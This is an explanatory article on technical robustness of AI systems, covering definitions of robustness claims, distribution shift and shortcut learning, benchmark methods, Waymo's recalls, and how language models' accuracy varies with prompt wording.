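# Technical robustness of AI systems: reliable performance across conditions and groups, and resistance to manipulation and misuse

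## What does it mean to call an AI system robust?

An AI system is technically robust if it keeps a stated measure of performance within a stated tolerance under a stated range of changes. These changes may be accidental, such as a new camera or a different mix of users, or deliberate, such as a picture altered to fool the system. Engineers, regulators and philosophers often mean different things by the word. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) began with about 100,000 search results, analysed 560 papers closely and concluded that the term was ill-defined. Some researchers used it to mean resistance to attack, while others meant tolerance of noise or poor light. They also used "performance" to mean accuracy, precision or running time.

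### Training data, test data and the average score

Most of the systems in question are machine-learning models, which derive a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. Grote, Genin and Sullivan illustrate this with a spam filter in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. A developer collects emails labelled "spam" or "not spam" and splits them into training data and test data. The developer uses the training data to search a large family of possible rules for one that labels emails correctly, then uses the test data to estimate how often that rule will be right on emails that played no part in the choice. A rule picked for doing well on the test data will look more accurate than it is, so strictly speaking, a test set can give a sound estimate only once.

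With enough test examples, the test score is probably close to the accuracy on future emails, but only if those emails come from the same probability distribution as the test emails. Deployment data, the inputs that arrive once people use the system, often come from a different distribution, and then this statistical guarantee no longer holds.

An average score can also hide differences between groups, and it changes with the mix of people using the system. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 96% of men's utterances right and 88% of women's. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it scores 92%, which doesn't show the gap. The same recogniser would score 94.4% in a call centre where 80% of callers are men and 89.6% in one where 80% are women. In a draft standard on testing neural networks, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) give a similar example, with an 80/20 split between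 male and female speakers, and class the resulting difference as a robustness concern.

### From "technical robustness" to "under any circumstances"

A group of experts convened by the European Commission brought the phrase "technical robustness" into European policy. As Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) recount in *Lost in Vagueness*, the group wanted trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and technically robust. In a passage of its 2019 ethics guidelines quoted in PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, the group wrote that systems should "reliably behave as intended", even when their surroundings change or other agents, human or artificial, act against them. It divided the requirement into four parts: resilience to attack and security; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility.

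So a dependable sensor and a defence against hackers ended up under one heading. *CSER advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, a comment on the draft, recommended keeping robustness and safety as separate requirements, but the final text combined them. The comment gave the analogy of a bridge that nobody would trust unless it was reliable, resilient to attack and safe for the people on it. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, in July 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 names robustness and cybersecurity separately.

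The 2022 ISO/IEC terminology standard defines robust systems as those that "maintain their level of performance, as intended by their developers, under any circumstances", as quoted in the TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025).

Nobody can test whether a system performs well in all circumstances. Any system that makes mistakes would fail, because a tester could present only the inputs it gets wrong and record an accuracy of zero. Tamponi and colleagues show that a more modest definition, in which a model is robust when small changes in input cause small changes in output, also has gaps. It doesn't specify how small the changes must be, which output matters, or whether the model must withstand every perturbation (a deliberate, limited change to an input, made to see whether the output changes) or only some. The answers depend on what the system is for, and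 supplying them turns the general definition into a specific one. The claim "our system is robust", without further detail, has the same gaps but makes them harder to notice.

The ISO/IEC draft of December 2025 repeats "under any circumstances", but its requirements are narrower. Testers must document the intended domain of use, state whether they are testing inside or outside it, and specify the perturbations. They must also fix a threshold before the assessment begins. A system counts as robust "along that property" if the measured drop stays below the threshold. ISO/IEC list the draft as still under development, with voting closed.

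### The four parts of a robustness claim

The philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote proposed a general definition of robustness in 2023, which Hornischer (2025) cites in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*. They call a system robust when a target changes little under certain interventions on a modifier. The target is whatever should stay stable, usually some measure of performance in use. The modifier is whatever changes, most often the input data. A complete robustness claim also specifies a domain, which is the range of changes it covers, and a tolerance, which is the largest loss it allows. Grote and colleagues add that both depend on context, with the domain set by what changes one can reasonably expect and the tolerance by how serious errors would be.

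In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if for every value m in D

d(T, T when M is set to m) ≤ α

where d measures how far the target has moved. The words "for every" do most of the work. The formula contains no averaging and no weighting by likelihood, so one bad value in D defeats the claim however rare it is. The formula also measures movement from a starting point, and is silent on whether the starting point was any good. (ISO/IEC use "domain" differently, for the inputs that a system is meant to handle. Here it always means the range of changes.)

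A brochure for hospitals might claim that the sensitivity of a skin-lesion classifier falls by at most 3 percentage points across five camera types and all skin tones. The target is sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the classifier flags. The modifiers are camera type and the patient's skin tone, and the tolerance is 3 points. The brochure omits the starting value, but if it is 90%, sensitivity must stay at or above 87%. Testers also need a specific list of skin tones. If they use six bands, the domain has 30 combinations of skin tone and camera type, and the claim holds only if the classifier reaches 87% in each.

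Now suppose the classifier scores 91% in 29 of the combinations and 61% in the last. If each combination has the same number of malignant lesions, the average is still exactly 90%, but the classifier falls 26 points below the floor for one group of patients on one camera.

The hospital also needs a target for specificity, which is the share of harmless lesions that the classifier doesn't flag. Without one, a classifier that flags every mole would pass, because its sensitivity is 100% on every camera and every skin type. Tamponi and colleagues use two video systems to illustrate that the right measure depends on what the system is for. In a filter that picks safe videos for children, it's better to leave out some acceptable ones than to let a harmful one through. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms.

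They also compare two real medical classifiers. Both are neural networks that detect disease in images, and researchers tested each by comparing a standard score for telling sick from healthy before and after a change. One network looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides. Its testers ran six kinds of attack on it, each at three strengths, and also recorded the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its testers ran no attacks, but trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. The phrase "robust medical image classifier" would describe both networks, but neither result can substitute for the other.

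The same form stretches over all the kinds of robustness that concern regulators and developers. The figures below are invented.

| | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | Sensitivity of the lesion classifier | Camera | Five named models | Fall of 3 points |
| Subgroups | Sensitivity of the lesion classifier | Which patients it serves | Six bands of skin tone | No band more than 3 points below the overall figure |
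| Manipulation | Share of road signs read correctly | Appearance of the sign | Any sticker covering up to 5% of the sign | Fall of 5 points |
| Misuse | Share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses | Wording of the request | Anything that outside testers can write in a day | Fall of 1 point |

A subgroup is a part of the population or of the inputs, defined by one or more attributes, for which testers measure performance separately. The domains in the last two rows are the start of a threat model, which describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. The misuse row fits least well, because there the user is the adversary and performing well means declining to help. A change of wording succeeds in this row if it gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, and such an input is called a jailbreak. A chatbot that refuses everything would score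 perfectly, as the classifier that flags every mole did, so this claim also needs a second target for the rate of over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

### Robustness and its neighbours

ISO/IEC (2021) lists robustness alongside resiliency, reliability, accuracy, safety, security and privacy, as separate properties that designers may want. A few cases show that they really are separate.

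Accuracy is the easiest property to distinguish from robustness. A classifier that is right 60% of the time on every camera, in every clinic and for every patient is robust but inaccurate. One that scores 95% in the laboratory but 70% on the ward is accurate on its test set but not robust. European standards committees now treat the two properties separately. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, shows a Part 4 on accuracy, and DIN also lists a Part 5 on robustness. Work on both parts began on 4 August 2026.

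Generalisation, in the strict sense, is success on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Grote and colleagues describe models that classify disease by relying on annotations in the margins of medical images. Such a model generalises well in this sense, because held-out images from the same hospital carry the same annotations, but it fails at a hospital whose staff mark images differently. Tocchetti and colleagues found authors who also use "generalisation" for performance under changed or hostile conditions, which makes it nearly a synonym of robustness. Readers therefore have to check which sense a paper uses.

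Reliability is harder to separate from robustness, since ISO/IEC (2023) treat robustness as one component of it. The TAID Working Group quote a definition of reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results. A lesion classifier that copes with every camera but runs on a server that crashes most afternoons is robust but unreliable. A label reader that has worked for years under fixed factory lights, but would fail in daylight, can fairly be called reliable while the lighting stays the same, though it is not robust. The Working Group define resilience as quick recovery after an incident, so a resilient system can still fail often.

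Security traditionally means keeping information confidential, unaltered and available. A thief who copies the patient photographs from a training set breaches security, but the system's predictions stay the same. Robustness can also fail without an attack, for example when fog on a lens ruins every prediction. Security and robustness overlap when someone tampers with inputs or training data to change what the system does.

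### Equal performance across groups: robustness or fairness?

Readers could reasonably suspect that the subgroup row of the table is really about fairness, and ISO/IEC's 2025 draft gives this some support. It states that measuring performance separately on inputs with and without some feature "is different from robustness", because the purpose is to understand the system's performance and perhaps improve it. But it also treats a change in the mix of male and female speakers as a robustness matter.

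A promise that overall accuracy will stay above some floor, whatever the mix of users, is equivalent to a promise that worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where the system does worst, will stay above that floor. Let a(g) be the system's accuracy in group g, and let w(g) be the share of users who belong to that group. Overall accuracy is the sum of w(g) × a(g) over all groups. However the shares vary, this sum can never fall below the lowest a(g), and it reaches that value when every user comes from the worst-served group. For the speech recogniser, the floor is 88%. The argument assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same while the mix changes, which is often untrue in practice, but it is enough to justify including subgroups in a robustness claim.

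Robustness requires a system's worst result to stay above a minimum, while fairness, in the sense used here, limits the gap between results for different groups. A system can therefore have one without the other. Suppose it is right 87% of the time for one group, which makes up three quarters of its users, and 99% of the time for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so it counts as robust if results may fall up to 3 points below that, but many people would call the 12-point gap between the groups unfair. If accuracy instead starts at 90% for both groups and falls to 70% for both in a new clinic, the system is no longer robust, even though it is still equally accurate for each group.

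Fairness also concerns what a decision is based on, and some of that fits the scheme. Hornischer suggests treating two loan applications as "relevantly similar" if they are identical apart from protected attributes such as gender or disability status. Robustness then requires the same decision on both. This test compares versions of a single applicant's file, so a lender could pass it even if its model predicted repayment much less accurately for women than for men.

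The word "intervention" is less apt for whole groups, because nobody can change a patient's skin tone and photograph the same lesion again. Testers compare different people, who may also differ in age, clinic and how advanced their disease is. These differences hardly matter when checking whether a system meets a minimum standard, since 61% is too low whatever the reason, but they make it much harder to find out what to repair.

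### Attackers and other people who respond

An intervention can come from an attacker, who studies the system and picks the setting that does the most harm. The definition covers this case because "for every value in D" includes the worst value, however unlikely it is. If anything, the definition suits attacks better than it suits weather. A developer can reasonably accept failure in a storm that comes once a century, but an attacker who learns of a rare failure will exploit it.

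For a claim about resistance to attack, the domain has to describe the moves an attacker is permitted, such as any sticker up to a given size, because an attacker will choose something outside any list of inputs. That makes the claim very hard to verify. ISO/IEC warn in the 2025 draft that statistical testing can find counterexamples but can't guarantee that none exist. Formal methods can supply proofs, though Tamponi and colleagues note that these rest on restrictive assumptions. Attackers may also use inputs outside the domain. The standard example is a sticker on a stop sign that makes a model classify it as a speed-limit sign. A proof about faint changes to pixels doesn't cover that attack, so the claim remains true even if the car fails to stop. Much of the argument about resistance to attack is about whether the domain includes the right attacks, and that varies with the use. Tamponi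 and colleagues observe that attacks of this kind are a crucial worry for self-driving cars but need not be one for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

Robustness is also harder to define when people who aren't attackers in the ordinary sense adapt to the model. Hornischer gives the example of a bank that uses a model to help decide on loans. Applicants learn what the model rewards and adjust their details accordingly, which changes the data the model receives. The bank can retrain the model, and the applicants can adjust again. No one can specify the domain once and for all, because it depends on the model being tested. A robustness claim can still cover a particular model over a particular period, but not the whole cycle of retraining and adjustment.

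### How much robustness can trust require?

Hornischer holds that behaviour must be robust to be trustworthy, but that robust behaviour may still deserve no trust at all, as with the classifier that is right 60% of the time everywhere. The reason for the first claim resembles an old puzzle about knowledge, in which someone glances at a stopped clock at the one minute when it happens to be right and has a true belief about the time, but not knowledge. A network that reads a stop sign correctly, but would have misread it with a small sticker attached, is in a comparable position. This argument is persuasive only if the behaviour has to hold up just in cases that are similar in ways that matter for the use. Otherwise, the epidemiologist's model would count as untrustworthy because of attacks that nobody will mount.

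Hornischer proves that a trustworthy system should not always be as robust as possible. Suppose that whenever a model reads an image of a handwritten digit as a 2, it must also read every image within some fixed small distance as a 2. One can alter a clear 2 in steps shorter than that distance until it is a clear 3. If the model reads the first image as a 2, it must read the next one as a 2 as well. The requirement then applies to that image, and so on, until the model must read the clear 3 as a 2. The only models that meet the requirement therefore read every image as a 2 or none of them. The argument assumes that one can get from any realistic image to any other in such steps, passing only through realistic images.

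A more general theorem does without that assumption and starts from four principles, each of which looks harmless:

- If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, then so is the model's immunity to being tricked into it.

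Together, the principles imply that trustworthy behaviour has no borderline, meaning that no input may have some neighbours on which the model shows the behaviour and others on which it doesn't. Classifying things usually requires a borderline, so we must either drop one of the principles or change the notion of robustness.

Hornischer tries three notions of robustness. The first, a fixed safety margin around every input, satisfies all four principles and so collapses, as with the digits. The second lets the margin shrink near the borderline, which avoids the collapse but gives up the third principle, and it is too weak. A typical network that answers "stop sign" when its score exceeds 0.9 has some margin around every such answer, however badly trained it is, and that margin may be smaller than a computer can represent. The third notion is probabilistic and requires most of the neighbourhood,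 say over 70%, to share the behaviour, with closer inputs counting for more. Hornischer considers this a promising middle course that needs more work.

The theorem does not apply to the lesion claim. The claim defines every loss relative to one fixed baseline, over a bounded list of conditions, so its guarantee does not carry over from one small change to the next. It also concerns a rate, so a mole on the border between harmless and malignant may change category with the camera while sensitivity barely moves. The theorem does rule out a stronger guarantee that a patient might well prefer, namely that no individual diagnosis will ever flip because of a small change to the photograph. Where a series of small changes can turn any realistic image into any other, only a classifier that gives everyone the same diagnosis could meet that guarantee.

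## Why does performance fall when conditions change?

Distribution shift is any difference between the data that developers used to train or test a system and the data the system receives in use. A shift can leave performance unharmed or make the system useless, depending on what has changed.

### Four kinds of shift

Let x stand for an input, such as a photograph of a mole, and y for its correct label, such as "malignant". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair. It can be factored as P(x) × P(y|x) or as P(y) × P(x|y), where the bar means "given". Three of the four kinds of shift are each a change in one of these factors.

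In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each output given an input, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, if a clinic buys a camera with a yellower flash, its photographs look different, but the link between what a photograph shows and the diagnosis is the same. The shift can still hurt a model's performance because the model has only an approximation of that link, and training corrected the approximation only where there were examples. On other inputs, the model's answers depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

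In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Sick people look just as they did, but there are more or fewer of them. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 people:

| Prevalence | Sick people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Share of flagged people who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 180/260, about 69% |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 18/116, about 16% |

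The last column, the positive predictive value, falls by more than 50 points although the model has not changed. Accuracy is 90% in both rows, so a claim of robustness to this shift would be true of accuracy but not of predictive value. A clinic that knows its own prevalence can calculate the predictive value for its patients without retraining the model. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, and odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49.

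These kinds of shift overlap. P(y|x) also changes under label shift, because the same X-ray indicates a lower probability of disease once the disease has become rare. Concept shift refers to cases where the link between inputs and labels has itself changed. In 2017, American cardiologists lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, so a reading of 135/85 now counted as high. Training a model on more data from before 2017 would only have reinforced the old label.

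Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of groups. P(x, y) is the sum of w(g) × P(x, y|g), where w(g) is again the share of group g, and only the shares w(g) change. The change in the mix of male and female callers that affected the speech recogniser's score was a shift of this kind.

Distribution shifts often occur together. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, the test pictures come from different cameras than the training pictures, and some species appear far more often than others (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*).

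### Shortcut learning

A shift hurts performance most when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the label in the training data. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the classifiers that relied on annotations in the margins of medical images were an example. If 95% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand, a model that uses only the ground to tell them apart will score about 95% on held-out photographs from the same collection, but it will label nearly all cows on a beach as camels.

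Training often fails to correct this, even though the shape of the animal is a better guide than the ground. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two causes in simple linear classifiers, which apply even in tasks where the reliable feature is easy to learn. The first is geometric. Training tends towards the rule that separates the examples with the smallest weights, and a rule that uses the ground for most photographs and shape for the exceptions can need smaller weights than one that uses shape throughout. The second is statistical. Early in training, most examples increase the weight on the ground, and later corrections shrink it so slowly that some remains whenever the developers stop training.

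In 2018, John Zech and colleagues documented a shortcut in a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai in New York. On new X-rays from the same two institutions, the network ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 93% of the time. At a third institution, in Indiana, it did so about 82% of the time. Networks could also tell which of the two original sources an X-ray came from in more than 99.9% of cases. Pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, so recognising the source helped in guessing the diagnosis. The researchers then built training sets in which pneumonia was ten times as common at one institution as at the other. This improved performance at those two institutions but not in Indiana. That experiment is better evidence for a shortcut than the original drop,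 which could have had many causes.

New conditions can also make a system fail without causing any wrong predictions. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described a system used in 11 Thai clinics to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In the laboratory, it had performed about as well as specialists. Its developers had designed it to reject photographs too poor to grade. Many of the nurses worked in rooms they couldn't darken, and the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%. Even if it had graded the rest accurately, a claim about the share of patients who get a result the same day would not have held.

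### Drift and feedback loops

Drift is distribution shift that builds up gradually, as slang, equipment or the mix of customers changes. No single day's data look strange, so errors can pile up before anyone notices. Retraining on recent data helps if the correct labels arrive soon enough, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan will be repaid.

In a feedback loop, the system's own outputs alter its later data. In an invented example, a hospital's model raises an alarm when a patient's risk of deterioration exceeds 20%. Of every 100 patients with a certain set of warning signs, 40 would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags all 100, doctors treat them, and only 10 deteriorate. A new model trained on those records will put the risk at 10% and raise no alarm, because the records show what happened after the first model's alarms led to treatment. Doctors then stop giving the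 early treatment, and 40 of every 100 such patients deteriorate. To avoid this, the hospital has to record which patients got treatment because of an alarm, and account for that when it retrains the model.

### How testers measure the loss

The easiest way to test a model under changed conditions is to damage the test data on purpose. A tester uses a program to add noise, blur, fog or compression errors to labelled images, keeps the original labels, and measures accuracy at several levels of severity. The best-known test set of this kind, ImageNet-C, is based on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. It contains 75 common corruptions (Gupta and Passerone, 2025, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*). Only the corruption changes, so the tester knows what caused any fall in accuracy. However, good results on these tests may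 not carry over to natural changes. Jeon and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison in which models that coped with synthetic shifts did not reliably cope with natural ones.

A second approach is to collect the test set again. ImageNet-V2 follows the original collection procedure as closely as possible, with new photographs. Accuracy fell even though the new test set was meant to match the original. ObjectNet instead changes the conditions deliberately, using photographs of objects taken from odd viewpoints.

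Testers can also hold back whole sites or periods, assigning all images from a given hospital, camera or year to either training or testing. A random split would put images from each hospital in both sets, so a model could score well by using shortcuts specific to those hospitals. Testers then repeat the process, holding back each site in turn. This method comes closest to showing a buyer how the system would perform at a new site, but it gives few data points. A study with five hospitals has only five examples of a new hospital, even if each one supplies thousands of slides.

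Testers use simulation for conditions that are rare or dangerous. They build a scene in a graphics engine, vary one factor at a time, such as the height of the sun or the thickness of fog, and record where the system fails on each version. A simulator can produce a thousand icy junctions in an afternoon. But its images differ from real ones, which is itself a covariate shift, and it covers only the rare conditions that someone thought to include.

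### Effective robustness

A model with higher accuracy on familiar data usually has higher accuracy on shifted data too. If researchers plot many models, with familiar accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical, the points often lie close to a straight line once both axes are suitably rescaled. A good score on shifted data may therefore mean only that the model is good in general. Effective robustness strips this out:

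effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts

Suppose the line predicts that a model scoring 75% on familiar data will score 50% on shifted data, and that one scoring 80% will score 56%. A model that scores 80% on familiar data and 56% on shifted data has an effective robustness of zero, although it beats most others. One that scores 75% and 62% has an effective robustness of 12 points.

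CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on captioned images from the web, stood far above the line for models trained on ImageNet alone. It did well even on sketches and paintings, which had defeated earlier models. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, suspected that it had simply seen many sketches and paintings already. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from artistic renditions. At least 7.9% of the roughly 200 million images in their web collection turned out to be renditions, about 16 million in all. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of about 57 million images and tested them on cleaned-up test sets:

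| Training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Same number, 13 million of them renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half its accuracy on them and most of its effective robustness there. Its accuracy on renditions was still 17.8%, well above chance, so some transfer remained. On unusual natural photographs, it kept its advantage over models trained on ImageNet. The loss on renditions was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues infer that even larger training sets would not change it. This is an extrapolation, since commercial models train on billions of images. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025)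 reports a similar pattern. Training on a wider variety of styles helped with an unseen style, and sketches helped most with clip art, but models that had seen similar images still did better.

So web-scale models still fall on lines, but each mixture of training data has its own line. A model's height above the ImageNet line partly reflects how much of the "shifted" data resembled its training data.

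Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about ImageNet-C in *LAION-C*. Web images already include many examples of blur and compression errors, so a high score no longer shows that a model can handle something new. They invented six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Models with similar scores on older tests scored very differently on this one, and the best of them matched or beat the best people. This result is more encouraging than the one for CLIP, though it concerns distorted photographs instead of drawings. The complaint matters less to someone who needs to read blurred number plates, who can use a model that learned about blur from the web. The score is misleading only if you use it to predict performance in conditions that nobody has listed.

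The line can also bend or reverse. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the points form a moon shape when the training data contain a misleading correlation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes a reversal that occurs when the training data contain both a misleading feature and many wrong labels, and the models fit those labels completely. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data then have lower accuracy on shifted data. This happened with coloured handwritten digits and with satellite photographs. In such cases, a team that picked the model with the best test score would tend to pick one that works badly elsewhere. Stopping training before the models had fitted the wrong labels restored the usual pattern.

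### Several shifts at once

Most of these tests change one thing at a time. Jeon and colleagues combined three kinds of change: a misleading correlation, scarce examples of some attribute values, and values absent from training. They compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, training more than 100,000 models. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but their effects did not simply add together. A misleading correlation alone was harder than the other two changes combined, and adding those two to it barely lowered accuracy further. Testers with limited resources therefore have reason to check first whether a model relies on misleading correlations.

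Broader training helped most. Starting from a version already trained on ImageNet, rather than from scratch, raised a small standard network's average score from 62% to 82% on the controlled datasets and from 54% to 62% on three real-world datasets. Jeon and colleagues also favour simple augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images, over more elaborate methods, including those that train for the worst-performing group. Their results support this less firmly for real-world data, where networks trained from scratch with augmentation averaged 51%, slightly below the plain network's 54%.

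General-purpose models did well on the controlled datasets and badly on the real ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got about 52% on wildlife, 26% on satellite images and 58% on tumour slides, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models may well do better, but the gap between the two kinds of dataset is still a reason not to judge a model by simple images of coloured shapes. Changing the wording of the prompt also moved one model's accuracy by 37 points.

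### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital considering a classifier has plenty of its own X-rays but often no reliable labels for them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels. The method takes several models and counts how often each pair gives the same answer, first on familiar data and then on the new data. When plotting models' accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on familiar data gives a strong straight line, agreement follows nearly the same line. The hospital can then fit the line to the agreement figures and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on its own X-rays from the model's known accuracy on familiar data.

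In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They scored how accurately each method ranked the models, with 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed ranking, and counted a method as effective if it scored above 0.7.

| Test data | Effective methods, out of 10 | Score of the agreement method |
|---|---|---|
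| Small photographs with synthetic corruptions | 9 | 0.99 |
| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations | 0 | 0.51 |
| Tumour slides from different hospitals | 2 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays of the worst-served group, ill women | 1 | −0.53 |

A hospital that used the agreement method to choose between models for the tumour slides would have tended to choose the worse one. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence causes the failures on subgroups. In a set of celebrity portraits where nearly all the blond people are women, models learn to treat being male as a sign of not being blond, and they misclassify blond men with high confidence. Models that share a shortcut will also agree with one another while being wrong. The predictions worked again when Yu and colleagues split a dataset into subgroups with no strong misleading correlation, so shortcuts seem to be the main problem, more than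 subgroups as such.

Even with a perfect ranking, the hospital would know only which model is best, and all of them may fall outside the tolerance. No method that uses only unlabelled inputs can detect a pure concept shift, because the inputs look the same and only the right answers have changed. The hospital would learn more from a few hundred carefully labelled local X-rays than from any of these methods.

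### Driverless cars on unfamiliar roads

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, has told the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, about a series of failures in uncommon conditions. In May 2025 it recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. The recall was a formality because Waymo had already updated the whole fleet by 26 December 2024.

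On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that, as an interim remedy, Waymo stopped its cars from operating at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed the conditions under which a robustness claim would have to hold, and left the model's behaviour in floods to be addressed later.

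Roadworks proved harder for Waymo's cars, 13 of which drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may have either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. Yet *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, three of them a few days after a further update. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide. In November Waymo issued another recall, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

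The rising vehicle counts mostly reflect a growing fleet, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn's closed-lane events. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) notes that the company also says its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. That can be true while the cars keep failing at closed lanes, because a rare condition has very little effect on an average over all driving.

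Several of these failures came more from poor judgement than from poor vision, and image benchmarks don't test judgement. The car in the flood had detected the water. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo cars received 12 citations over stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025, and their software had prioritised getting out of other vehicles' way over staying still. Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

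## Do language models answer the same question equally well in different words?

A language model generates text in reply to a prompt, the text a user gives it. Two people who want the same information rarely type the same prompt. One may write a full sentence, while another leaves out short words, misspells others and adds "please". Wording is therefore a condition that varies in the use of a language model, as the camera does for a lesion classifier. For example, a model's clinical accuracy can fall when patients describe symptoms in their own words. This variation comes from ordinary use, not from an attacker choosing words to defeat a safeguard.

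Testers usually start from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They vary the spelling, spacing, tone, order or phrasing of each question without changing the correct answer, then compare the model's accuracy on the original and altered questions. The target is the share of correct answers, and the domain is the list of alterations. Keeping the correct answer the same is the hard part. A tester can safely replace "30 minutes" with "half an hour", but deleting even the word "of" can make a quantity ambiguous.

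### Typos, padding and paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, sort such alterations into four families:

- Word manipulation adds typos or extra spaces, drops small words, and splits or merges words.
- Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation.
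- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

They count an alteration as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with the four riskiest word-level alterations, and all but five (99.8%) passed. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. These checks show that a careful reader could still answer the questions, but not that the questions resemble what real users type. The default setting gives every word an even chance of a typo, which makes the questions messier than most people's prompts.

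The table gives the fall in accuracy, in points, under the most harmful alteration in each family, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word manipulation | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
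| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The largest average fall in accuracy, from 43% to 22%, comes from a single small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with quotation marks around the prompt. An accuracy of 22% is no better than guessing, so probably many of the model's replies contained no readable answer.

Typos lowered GPT-5's scores the most, while runs of extra spaces lowered Claude's the most. Splitting or merging words lowered Claude's scores by less than 2 points. The averages are also uncertain because they rest on only six benchmarks. The 95% interval for GPT-5's 9.3 points runs from about 4 to 17. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with very little internal reasoning, which probably makes it look worse than it would at its usual settings. Their results don't cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, or any version of Google's Gemini.

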